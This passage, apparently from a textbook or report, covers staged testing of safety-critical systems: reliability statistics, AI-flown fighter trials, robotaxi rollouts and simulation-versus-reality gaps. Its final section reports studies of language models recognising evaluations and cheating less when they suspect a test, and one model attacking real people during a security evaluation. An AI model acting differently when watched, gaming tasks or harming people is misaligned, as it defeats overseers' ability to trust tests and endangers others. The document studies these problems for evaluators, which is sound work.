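The same arithmetic applies to road deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

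Real trials often break the rule's assumptions:

- **The runs are independent.** If the 300 runs took place on ten sunny days, they count as only ten trials for a fault that depends on the day's weather, and the limit for such a fault is about 26 per cent.
- **The trial resembles later use.** CrowdStrike's early releases did not, because none of them used the last field.
- **The system stays the same.** *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence of reliability only for the version tested. A repair can introduce a new fault, so strictly the count starts again after each change.
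- **Somebody notices every failure.** If reviewers catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The record also has to include the type of each failure. A monitor can fail by braking a car unnecessarily or by letting it drive into danger, and the second is usually worse. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log only counts failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from it, even when trying to be cautious.

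### Where testing runs out

For the most critical systems, no trial can be long enough to measure their reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

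Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common ones appear first. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time was nearly 12 times as long by the 130th failure as by the 40th, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for one experimental program and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

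Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean record predicts for someone who knows nothing else about the system. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of *t* more is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50 per cent. Other evidence, such as the record of a similar system, can improve this estimate. But if testers run a system for 1,000 hours and want to claim that it will probably last a million, nearly all of their confidence has to come from what they believed before the test.

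The formula also gives a reason to expand in stages. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of completing the next 100 without one is 91 per cent, and for the next 10 it is 99 per cent. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, from 2014, applies this bootstrapping argument to airliners. A new type might make 1,000 test flights before approval, whereas the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights. The tests cannot support a prediction for the type's whole life, but they may support one for a small fleet over six months. If that fleet has no failures in those months, its flights become evidence for a larger fleet.

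In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) propose a similar approach for cars. A company could begin deployment when the expected level of safety is acceptable, even if uncertain, provided that it uses feedback from the road to reduce the uncertainty quickly. The weakness is that other road users bear the risk in the meantime, and the approach relies on a company under commercial pressure to act on bad news.

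Faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible since these results appeared. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found that the basic limits still held. With millions of simulated hours, the main doubt shifts from the number of runs to whether the test setup is correct and can detect wrong answers.

### AI pilots in a real fighter

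The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. It has taken learning-based controllers from simulation to live flight against a human opponent. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator competition held by the defence research agency DARPA. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the score was five to nil, but that nobody had yet trained the agents to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

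*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes software-in-the-loop and then hardware-in-the-loop simulation before the ACE programme's live flights. DARPA had also planned a stage with smaller aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the X-62A let the programme skip that stage and save a year or more.

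In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew the aircraft over several days against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot on board. The flights revealed no major problems but differed from the simulation in some ways. DARPA called the differences normal but did not describe them, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the simulation were wrong.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew for two weeks against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The AI agents began with defensive manoeuvres before flying nose to nose with the F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at up to 1,200 miles an hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the safety pilots could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights.

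Over the campaign's 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Engineers could switch between sets of algorithms in minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and sometimes uploaded new software during a flight. This is an excellent way to develop a controller, but the flights are poor evidence of reliability because few of them can have tested the same software. Even 21 flights of a single version without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its failure rate was below about 13 per cent per flight.

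DARPA's programme manager made the more modest claim that the team could test such agents safely. The flights support that claim, but they are weaker evidence about combat, because the X-62A had no real-world sensors and its opponents cooperated with the test. Officials also declined to say how often the AI had won.

### Driverless cars, one limit at a time

Waymo's expansion in San Diego shows how a company can loosen several limits in turn. In July 2026, Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, reported that Waymo would remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. In September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up in San Diego, Denver and Tampa, Waymo began gradually opening the service to the public. This brought the service to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi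 service to 3 major US cities*.

On 14 October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could order a ride. Later that month, the company was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in San Diego and four other areas, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Regulators also set some of the limits. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission had to approve a wider service area in the state, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026).

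Removing the supervisors, admitting more riders and enlarging the area each add a different risk, so if collisions increase after one of these steps, engineers know where to look first. But in San Diego, Waymo went from supervised cars to a service for everyone in little more than three months, so it must have relied heavily on its record elsewhere. It is uncertain how far that record applies to a new city, which may have unfamiliar junctions, weather and driving habits. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

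Limits on area also do not protect against a bad software update if every city receives it at once. A company that updates every city together needs a canary release for each update too, starting with a few cars.

### Slow supervisors and missing conditions

DeKort (2019), in *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!*, disputes the assumption that a human observer can react fast enough to prevent harm, and would rather test and train automated cars in simulation. Simple arithmetic supports this concern, since a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres if a supervisor takes two seconds to respond. An aircraft flying at 1,200 miles an hour covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a safety pilot who waited until the last moment would be too late.

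Supervision can still work if the other limits leave enough time. At 10 metres per second, the same driver travels only 20 metres before reacting. Pilots can agree in advance to disengage the AI as soon as the aircraft leave the planned geometry, instead of judging each pass as it happens. If even this is too slow, the trial needs an automatic monitor, and dangerous manoeuvres should stay in simulation until the monitor has worked reliably there. But simulation can't fully replace the live trial, because it includes only the human reactions that someone modelled.

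Another objection is that a trial's limits exclude the conditions that matter. A controller tested at low speed on dry roads may fail at high speed in rain, and an air traffic tool that passes its trials in light traffic may fail in heavy traffic. Google warns that a release at a quiet time of day is unlikely to expose faults that appear only under heavy load.

Engineers can often create the difficult condition on a small scale. If the payment company sends 1 per cent of its traffic to 0.5 per cent of its computers, each of those computers carries twice the normal load while 99 per cent of customers are unaffected. The company can also widen the limits of the trial step by step, as test pilots do, and make no claims about conditions it has not yet tested.

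A small trial cannot reproduce effects that depend on the whole population. If a new control program makes all of a country's heat pumps switch on at the same moment, the voltage on the electricity grid may drop, but switching on 1 per cent of them together will hardly affect it. Engineers have to study this effect on a simulated grid with a few real heat pumps connected to it, and then watch for it as they expand the trial.

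## Deciding when to move up a rung

A gate is the set of written conditions that a system must meet before testing moves up a rung. Besides requiring the system to pass all tests, the gate should list which faults the tests can and can't find, because a faulty system will also pass if none of the tests could reveal its fault.

### What to write into a gate

Suppose engineers have finished testing the sliding table's control unit on the bench and now want to connect the real motor. Their gate might look like this:

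| Part of the gate | Entry for the sliding table |
|---|---|
| Faults the bench can reveal | Overflow, late control steps, crossed wires, no reaction to a stuck sensor |
| Evidence that it would reveal them | The tests catch at least 19 of 20 faults planted on purpose |
| Doubts that only the real table can settle | The actuator's delay, friction, which way the motor turns |
| Tests to repeat after a change | New gain: stability and overshoot. New compiler: model against code on the target processor |

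In fault seeding, a colleague makes copies of the control code, puts one known fault in each, and runs the usual tests on them. If the longest move in the test set is 30 mm, the copy with the 16-bit overflow will pass. The engineers then know they need to test longer moves, whether or not the real code has this fault.

Seeding also gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain. If the tests catch 16 of 20 planted faults and 8 genuine ones, there were probably about 10 genuine faults (8/0.8), so about two remain. This assumes both kinds are equally hard to find, but planted faults are often simpler, so the true number may be higher. Even if the tests catch all 20, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the tests miss fewer than about 14 per cent of such faults.

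Even the best tests will miss some planted faults, such as a motor direction reversed in both the code and the plant model. Motor direction is therefore one of the open questions to test at the next rung.

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) outlines twelve criteria that the company reviews before it approves a software release for its driverless cars. For collision avoidance, for example, it compares the software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. It also compares the predicted collision rate with those of human drivers and earlier releases. For severe crashes, reviewers consider how often testing still finds new kinds of dangerous scenario. This is a practical measure of remaining doubt, because if testing found ten new kinds in the past month, there are probably more to find.

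The review considers the vehicle, the operating conditions, the locations and the number of cars. But Favarò and colleagues give no numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. Waymo (2025) notes that the industry has no consensus on how to make the case for deployment.

### One small car in four setups

A pass on one rung is worth more if it predicts the result on the next. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this in Munich with a small indoor car that had a camera and a depth sensor. They built a simulated copy of the car and its tracks, and ran the same driving tests in four setups:

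- **Simulation.** The car, its surroundings and its sensor data were all simulated.
- **Real car, simulated scene.** The real car drove across the floor, but its software received simulated sensor data. Tracking cameras followed the car, and the simulator moved its copy to match. Engineers call this vehicle-in-the-loop testing.
- **Mixed reality.** The software received real sensor data with simulated obstacles added.
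- **Reality.** The car, the sensor data and the obstacles were all real.

The researchers tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. They had trained it on nearly 180,000 images, including mirrored copies, from 50 real laps. The other was a modular system that found obstacles in the depth readings, planned a path around them and followed it.

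In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections soon after bends. In the hard one, one obstacle stood on a bend and another immediately after it. The third scenario used a new room with a different track, floor colour and background. A run failed if the car left the road or hit an obstacle. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Scenario | Driving system | Simulation | Real car, simulated scene | Mixed reality | Reality |
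|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera network | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Camera network | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | Camera network | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room | Modular | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The camera network performed better than simulated in the hard scenario and worse in the new room, so a fixed safety margin could not correct both errors. Anyone who relied on simulation to decide whether to move up a rung would have rejected a system that worked in the hard scenario and approved one that failed in the new room.

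The camera network was trained on real images, and the simulated ones looked different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The researchers think that, in the new room, the simulated scenery hid how unfamiliar the real surroundings were.

The simulated car turned left with a radius of about 1 metre, compared with the real car's 1.8 metres. The vehicle-in-the-loop setup removed this error by using the real car, but the camera network still failed all five runs because it was receiving simulated images.

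With the modular system, the researchers could bypass obstacle detection and give the planner the true positions of the obstacles. All eight runs in simulation and all eight in reality then succeeded. The gap between the simulated and real paths, by a measure that follows both in order, fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The planner and the car were unchanged, so the four earlier real failures must have come from detection. Those failures had not appeared in simulation because its depth data was clean. The evidence about the camera network's failures is less direct, because it has no separate detection step to bypass.

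The number of runs was small. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split as lopsided as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, but the figure is about 8 per cent for 0 of 8 against 4 of 8, and 10 per cent for 0 of 3 against 3 of 3. The exact match between mixed reality and reality is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 4 failures in 8 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16 and 84 per cent. That evidence is strengthened by the cars hitting obstacles at the same place in both setups. In the vehicle-in-the-loop runs, the car failed at a different obstacle.

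Mixed reality has its own errors. The simulated obstacles lined up well with real ones near the centre of the camera's view, but poorly when two stood side by side 1.6 metres away. The study also used a toy-scale car on two indoor tracks, and its simulator was not fully photorealistic. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco accept that this may have exaggerated the differences, though they expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators. The failure rates therefore don't carry over to road vehicles, but the study does show that a more realistic setup helps only if the added realism is in the part that matters for the test.

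Few studies trace a difference between simulation and reality from the sensors to the test result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and sorts their measurements into sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 measured more than one of these. Measuring only the images doesn't show whether more realistic images would change which cars crash.

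### Combining many cheap runs with few real ones

If simulation predicts reality reasonably well, engineers can use it to get more information from each real run. They choose *n* cases at random, run each one both in reality and in simulation, and then simulate many more cases chosen in the same way. Let *R* be the average real result, *S* the average simulated result for the same *n* cases, and *M* the average for the additional simulated cases. The combined estimate is

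*R* + *b*(*M* − *S*),

where *b* is a weight.

Suppose the result is a car's closest distance to an obstacle. In 36 real runs the average is 1.30 metres. The simulation gives an average of 1.50 metres for those 36 cases but 1.40 for thousands of others, which suggests that the 36 cases were easier than usual. With *b* = 0.9, the estimate becomes 1.30 + 0.9 × (1.40 − 1.50), or 1.21 metres. The simulated distances are too long on average, but a constant error affects *M* and *S* equally and cancels out.

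The gain depends on the correlation *r* between the real and simulated results for the same cases. If the real results have standard deviation *σ* and the simulated ones *τ*, and simulation is plentiful, the variance of the estimate is

(*σ*² − 2*brστ* + *b*²*τ*²) / *n*.

This variance is smallest when *b* = *rσ*/*τ*, where it equals *σ*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*. The real runs alone would give *σ*²/*n*, so simulation multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*². At *r* = 0.8 this factor is 0.36, so 36 real runs with simulation give the same variance as 100 without it. At *r* = 0.3 the factor is 0.91, so the engineers would still need 91 real runs.

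In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that with only *k* additional simulations, *r*² has to be multiplied by *k*/(*k* + *n*). With 36 real runs, a correlation of 0.8 and 400 additional simulations, the estimate is as precise as one from 87 real runs. They tested the method on real driving at intersections, with 138 paired cases and 781 additional simulations. The correlation for the closest distance to another vehicle was above 0.9, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real cases. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by less than 1 per cent. They then used some of the robot pairs to train a program that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but it left fewer pairs for the estimate, so the variance fell by only about 6 per cent.

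Correlation can be low even when two rungs nearly always agree. Take 100 paired tests with these results:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 85 | 3 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 2 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 87 per cent of cases, but the simulation caught only two of the five real failures. The three it missed are cases of false confidence, and another ten cases are false alarms. In most projects, false confidence is much more dangerous. The correlation between the verdicts is about 0.2, so adding simulations would reduce the variance by only 4 per cent. A gate should therefore require all four counts: failures caught, failures missed, false alarms and correct passes.

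Researchers who test robots have adopted a related method called prediction-powered inference, which uses a few true measurements to correct many easily obtained predictions. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested two control policies on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. Combining 60 paired trials with hundreds of additional simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25 per cent at a correlation of 0.72, and by more than 20 per cent at 0.59. When they limited the test to easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer reduced the number of real trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to delicate manipulation tasks.

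These savings are smaller than the factor 1 − *r*² suggests, partly because Badithela and colleagues fix *b* at 1. If the real and simulated results are equally spread out, the variance is then multiplied by 2(1 − *r*), which reduces it only when *r* is above 0.5. In return, their confidence intervals are valid even for small samples, whereas the interval can be too narrow when engineers estimate *b* and the variance from a few pairs. The correlation is also uncertain. A measured value of 0.8 from 36 pairs is compatible with a true value between about 0.64 and 0.89, so the 36 runs could give the same precision as anywhere from 61 to 179 real runs alone.

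None of these methods helps with a rare failure that the simulator can't produce. Suppose glare makes the real car crash in one case in 1,000, and the simulator doesn't model glare. The simulated crash rate is zero in both the paired and the additional cases, so *M* − *S* is zero and the estimate is the real average. The chance that 36 real runs include at least one such crash is 3.5 per cent. If they include none, the estimate is zero, and by the 3/*n* rule the engineers can claim only that the crash rate is below about 8 per cent. More simulations would not change either figure. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages and doesn't measure the risk of rare, severe outcomes.

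### Choosing the best candidate

Sometimes the purpose of a gate is to choose which of several versions moves up. The simulator then only needs to rank them correctly. *PolaRiS* (2025) judges simulators by the correlation between simulated and real success rates and by how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, the second measure finds the largest real performance gap between it and any policy the simulator wrongly ranked against it, then averages these gaps across all policies. Swapping two policies with real success rates of 80 and 40 per cent therefore counts far more than swapping two at 81 and 80 per cent.

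*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators by how well they rank five robot policies, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. On a scale where 1 means the same order as in reality and 0 means no relationship, the simulators averaged 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. Scores varied widely by test condition, with one simulator scoring 1.0 when the instructions were reworded and 0 when the lighting or image quality changed. With only five policies, a random order would score at least 0.7 about 12 per cent of the time.

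A little training of the policies in the best simulator raised that simulator's score from 0.70 to 0.88. With more training, the policies' weaknesses in simulation no longer matched their weaknesses in reality, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. Training also changes the system under test, so a gate that uses this method should apply the same training to every candidate and not treat the simulated success rate as the original policy's.

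A simulator can rank policies correctly and still misjudge how often each one succeeds. *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs a robot's real surroundings in simulation, and it ranked three policies correctly on both of the tasks tested. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.99, but three policies can be ordered in only six ways, so a simulator could get the order right by chance. In all but one case, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Such a simulator could help a team choose the best policy, but a team that required 80 per cent success in simulation would reject a policy that succeeds 85 per cent of the time in reality.

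### Which results survive a change

Many small changes can add up to a large risk. The experimental F-16's flight tests led to 240 change requests. If that many changes were made, each with a 1 per cent chance of breaking something that used to work, there would be a 91 per cent chance that at least one did. Engineers repeat earlier tests to catch such faults, which is called regression testing. Repeating every test may take too long, so they need to know which results a change affects.

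Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues recommend recording which comparison between simulation and reality supports each claim. Engineers can then look up which claims a change affects. A new gain for the sliding table affects its stability but not its wiring. A new motor affects the delay, and therefore every simulation that used the old figure. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, so all the tests of its behaviour need repeating. Updating the simulator also counts as a change, since the new version may match reality better in some conditions and worse in others.

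The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. In Munich, the camera network completed every real run in the first room and failed every run in the second. No new software version signals such a change, so engineers have to monitor the system in use. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checking after release whether the cars still meet the measures on which their approval was based.

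Engineers can check whether a shortened set of regression tests is good enough by occasionally running the full set and counting what the short one missed. They should add a test for every fault they fix. They should also keep some cases that developers never see, or the software may gradually pass more of the tests without becoming more reliable.

### Skipping, adding or returning to a rung

Whether to skip a rung depends on which doubts it could settle and what it would cost to settle them later. Suppose a bench costs €50,000. There is a 20 per cent chance that the system has a fault the bench can reveal, the bench would catch 80 per cent of such faults, and each would cost €400,000 more to deal with on the next rung. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.8 × €400,000, or €64,000, so the bench is worth building. If the chance of a fault were 10 per cent, the saving would be €32,000 and the team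 could skip the bench. This calculation should not be used if the fault could injure someone on the next rung.

An extra rung is useful when the next one would make too many things real at once, or when only a dangerous test could otherwise settle an important doubt. In the Munich study, mixed reality let the researchers test obstacle detection on real sensor data without putting real obstacles in the car's way. If the doubt had been about braking, the real car in a simulated scene would have been enough. The test platform that Cui and colleagues built for automated cars varies the mix case by case, with more real vehicles and equipment where earlier comparisons showed a poor match with real drives, and more simulated ones where the match was good.

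Engineers can save the more expensive setup for cases where the simulation's error could change the result. If a simulated car stops 0.3 metres from an obstacle, and earlier comparisons with the real car showed errors of up to 0.5 metres, the result is inconclusive and engineers should repeat the test with the real car. If the simulated car stops 3 metres away, they don't need to repeat the test unless they have another reason to doubt the simulation.

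When a fault appears on a higher rung, engineers should go back to the lowest rung on which they can reproduce it. If a lower rung should have revealed the fault but didn't, earlier passes on that rung for the same question no longer count. For example, if the sliding table's bench left out the actuator's 80-millisecond delay, the engineers have to correct the model and repeat every stability test. The overflow tests remain valid because they don't depend on the delay.

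## Testing a system that can tell it is being tested

Passing a test at one stage is evidence about the next only if the system responds to the same inputs in the same way when its actions have real effects. This is a safe assumption for the sliding table's controller. The bench may have smoother sensor noise than the real table, but the control code makes no use of that difference. A system that can recognise such a difference could use an otherwise harmless flaw in the test setup to tell that it is being tested, and may then behave well on the bench but not in service.

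### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen deliberately built diesel cars that could detect emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in certain models turned the full emissions controls on only during those tests. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, which announced the official notice of September 2015, lists affected four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

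More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the software would have detected those too. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the discovery began in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University raised questions about the cars' emissions on the road. When regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The road measurements worked because an instrument can measure exhaust gas whatever the car's software does.

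### When recognition distorts a result

Volkswagen's engineers had to write their test detector, but a language model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined two models whose developers release versions from several stages of training. The models' internal states already differed between tests and ordinary conversations after the first stage, and the difference was clearer after the next.

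This distorts a test only if the model also acts on the distinction. Suppose an agent cheats on 5 per cent of the tasks it takes for tests and 30 per cent of those it takes for real work. It recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests. It will then cheat on 7.5 per cent of test tasks and 27.5 per cent of real ones. In general, let *q* be the share of tests it recognises, *f* the share of real tasks it mistakes for tests, *a* its rate of cheating when it assumes a test, and *b* its rate when it doesn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the test understates the real rate by

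(*q* − *f*)(*b* − *a*).

The first factor is the agent's ability to tell tests from use, and the second is how much its behaviour changes as a result. If either is zero, recognition does not bias the test. How often a model mentions testing is only a rough guide to *q* and is not in the formula.

### Mentioning a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which summarises AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test during real use too. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a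 real deployment still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15 to 55 per cent.

A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it did not recognise one. Heidari and colleagues gave six openly available models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it recognised a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The comparison can expose unrealistic tests, but the report warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

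### Telling tests from use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify each one. For each record, a model answered up to five versions of the question, chosen because they worked well for that model. The AUC, the measure used in the kidney trial, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family, so the problem is likely to grow.

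These scores show how well a model can tell whether it is being tested when someone asks. During a task, a model may never consider the question, and Li and colleagues did not measure how often models do or whether they then act differently.

### Acting differently

The clearest change appears in a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Models received a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a line identifying the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but its predecessor's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative.

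*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap (a difference in how often they went along with requests) of more than 1 per cent. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six of their models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the success rate in opposite directions. A model can therefore fail a test because it misjudges what the test is about, even if it would handle the real situation well.

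For Mythos 5.2, the size of *b* − *a* remains unclear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether test awareness made those choices better or worse.

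A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed, so the mistaken reasoning doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model reasons that the scene is a simulation.

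### Tests built from real records

Building the test from real use can shrink *q* − *f*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model wrote the next reply, and automated graders checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations to check the forecast.

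They also compared how much each kind of conversation looked like a test to one model, GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real use | Simulated from records | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

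The method correctly predicted whether prohibited content would become more or less frequent for 12 of the 13 kinds whose frequency changed by at least half between models. Tests made from deliberately difficult prompts were right for seven. For GPT-5.4, though, the method's forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

Williams and colleagues' prediction was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. With those removed, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. As with Starliner's emulator, an unrealistic component made the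 test inaccurate even though the inputs were realistic.

Agents are harder to test this way because they use tools, and a new agent with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. With the basic imitation, it chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is encouraging, but the team had refined the imitation against this particular judge, and a more capable model might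 still notice a difference.

Old records leave other gaps:

- **Rare failures.** A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.
- **New abilities.** If a new model has tools that its predecessor lacked, the records contain no situations in which users relied on them.
- **Traces of the old model.** Li and colleagues found that a conversation's original author affected how test-like it looked, even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages.
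- **Access.** Outsiders rarely have a company's records. OpenAI found that public chat records from two to three years earlier still gave surprisingly accurate forecasts, but the accuracy fell most for technical and agentic misbehaviour.

### When blocked actions look different

Shadow mode avoids the problem of old records because its inputs are live. Live inputs are nearly enough for testing a program that reads X-rays, because its answers don't affect the next image.

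An agent usually sees the results of its actions. Suppose the water company runs a maintenance agent in shadow mode, and the isolation blocks the agent's order for a replacement valve. When the agent checks the list of orders and finds the valve missing, it may order another, which makes it look faulty. It may also infer that its actions have no effect, and its later behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it would behave in live use. If each blocked action has a 5 per cent chance of leaving a sign like the missing order, 20 independent blocked actions have a 64 per cent chance of leaving at least one.

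The company can return a simulated confirmation, but the order list, the budget and the delivery date then have to agree with it. After a few more actions, much of what the agent sees is simulated, and the test loses the main advantage of shadow mode. Engineers can instead reset the agent after each action to match what the staff did, as they did with the pump controller's stored speed. This keeps the surroundings consistent, but it can hide slow faults in the same way, and it fills the agent's history with decisions it didn't make.

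Engineers can also make live use look more like the test. If live and shadow actions pass through the same gateway, with the same delays and the same form of reply, the system can't use those features to tell them apart. It can still use the order list, unless the list's contents match too.

### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers can look for test recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They took the average difference between the paired activations as a direction and measured how far new prompts lay along it. In all six models, this measure separated real conversations from test questions with an AUC above 0.7 at the best-performing layer. But it correlated only weakly with whether the model's answer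 mentioned testing, at below 0.19 in every layer. Monitoring only what a model writes can therefore miss a distinction present in its activations.

It is less certain what the direction represents. Questions from an honesty test differ from ordinary chats in style and subject, so the measurement may partly detect exam-like wording. A classifier with an AUC just above 0.7 would also misclassify many cases.

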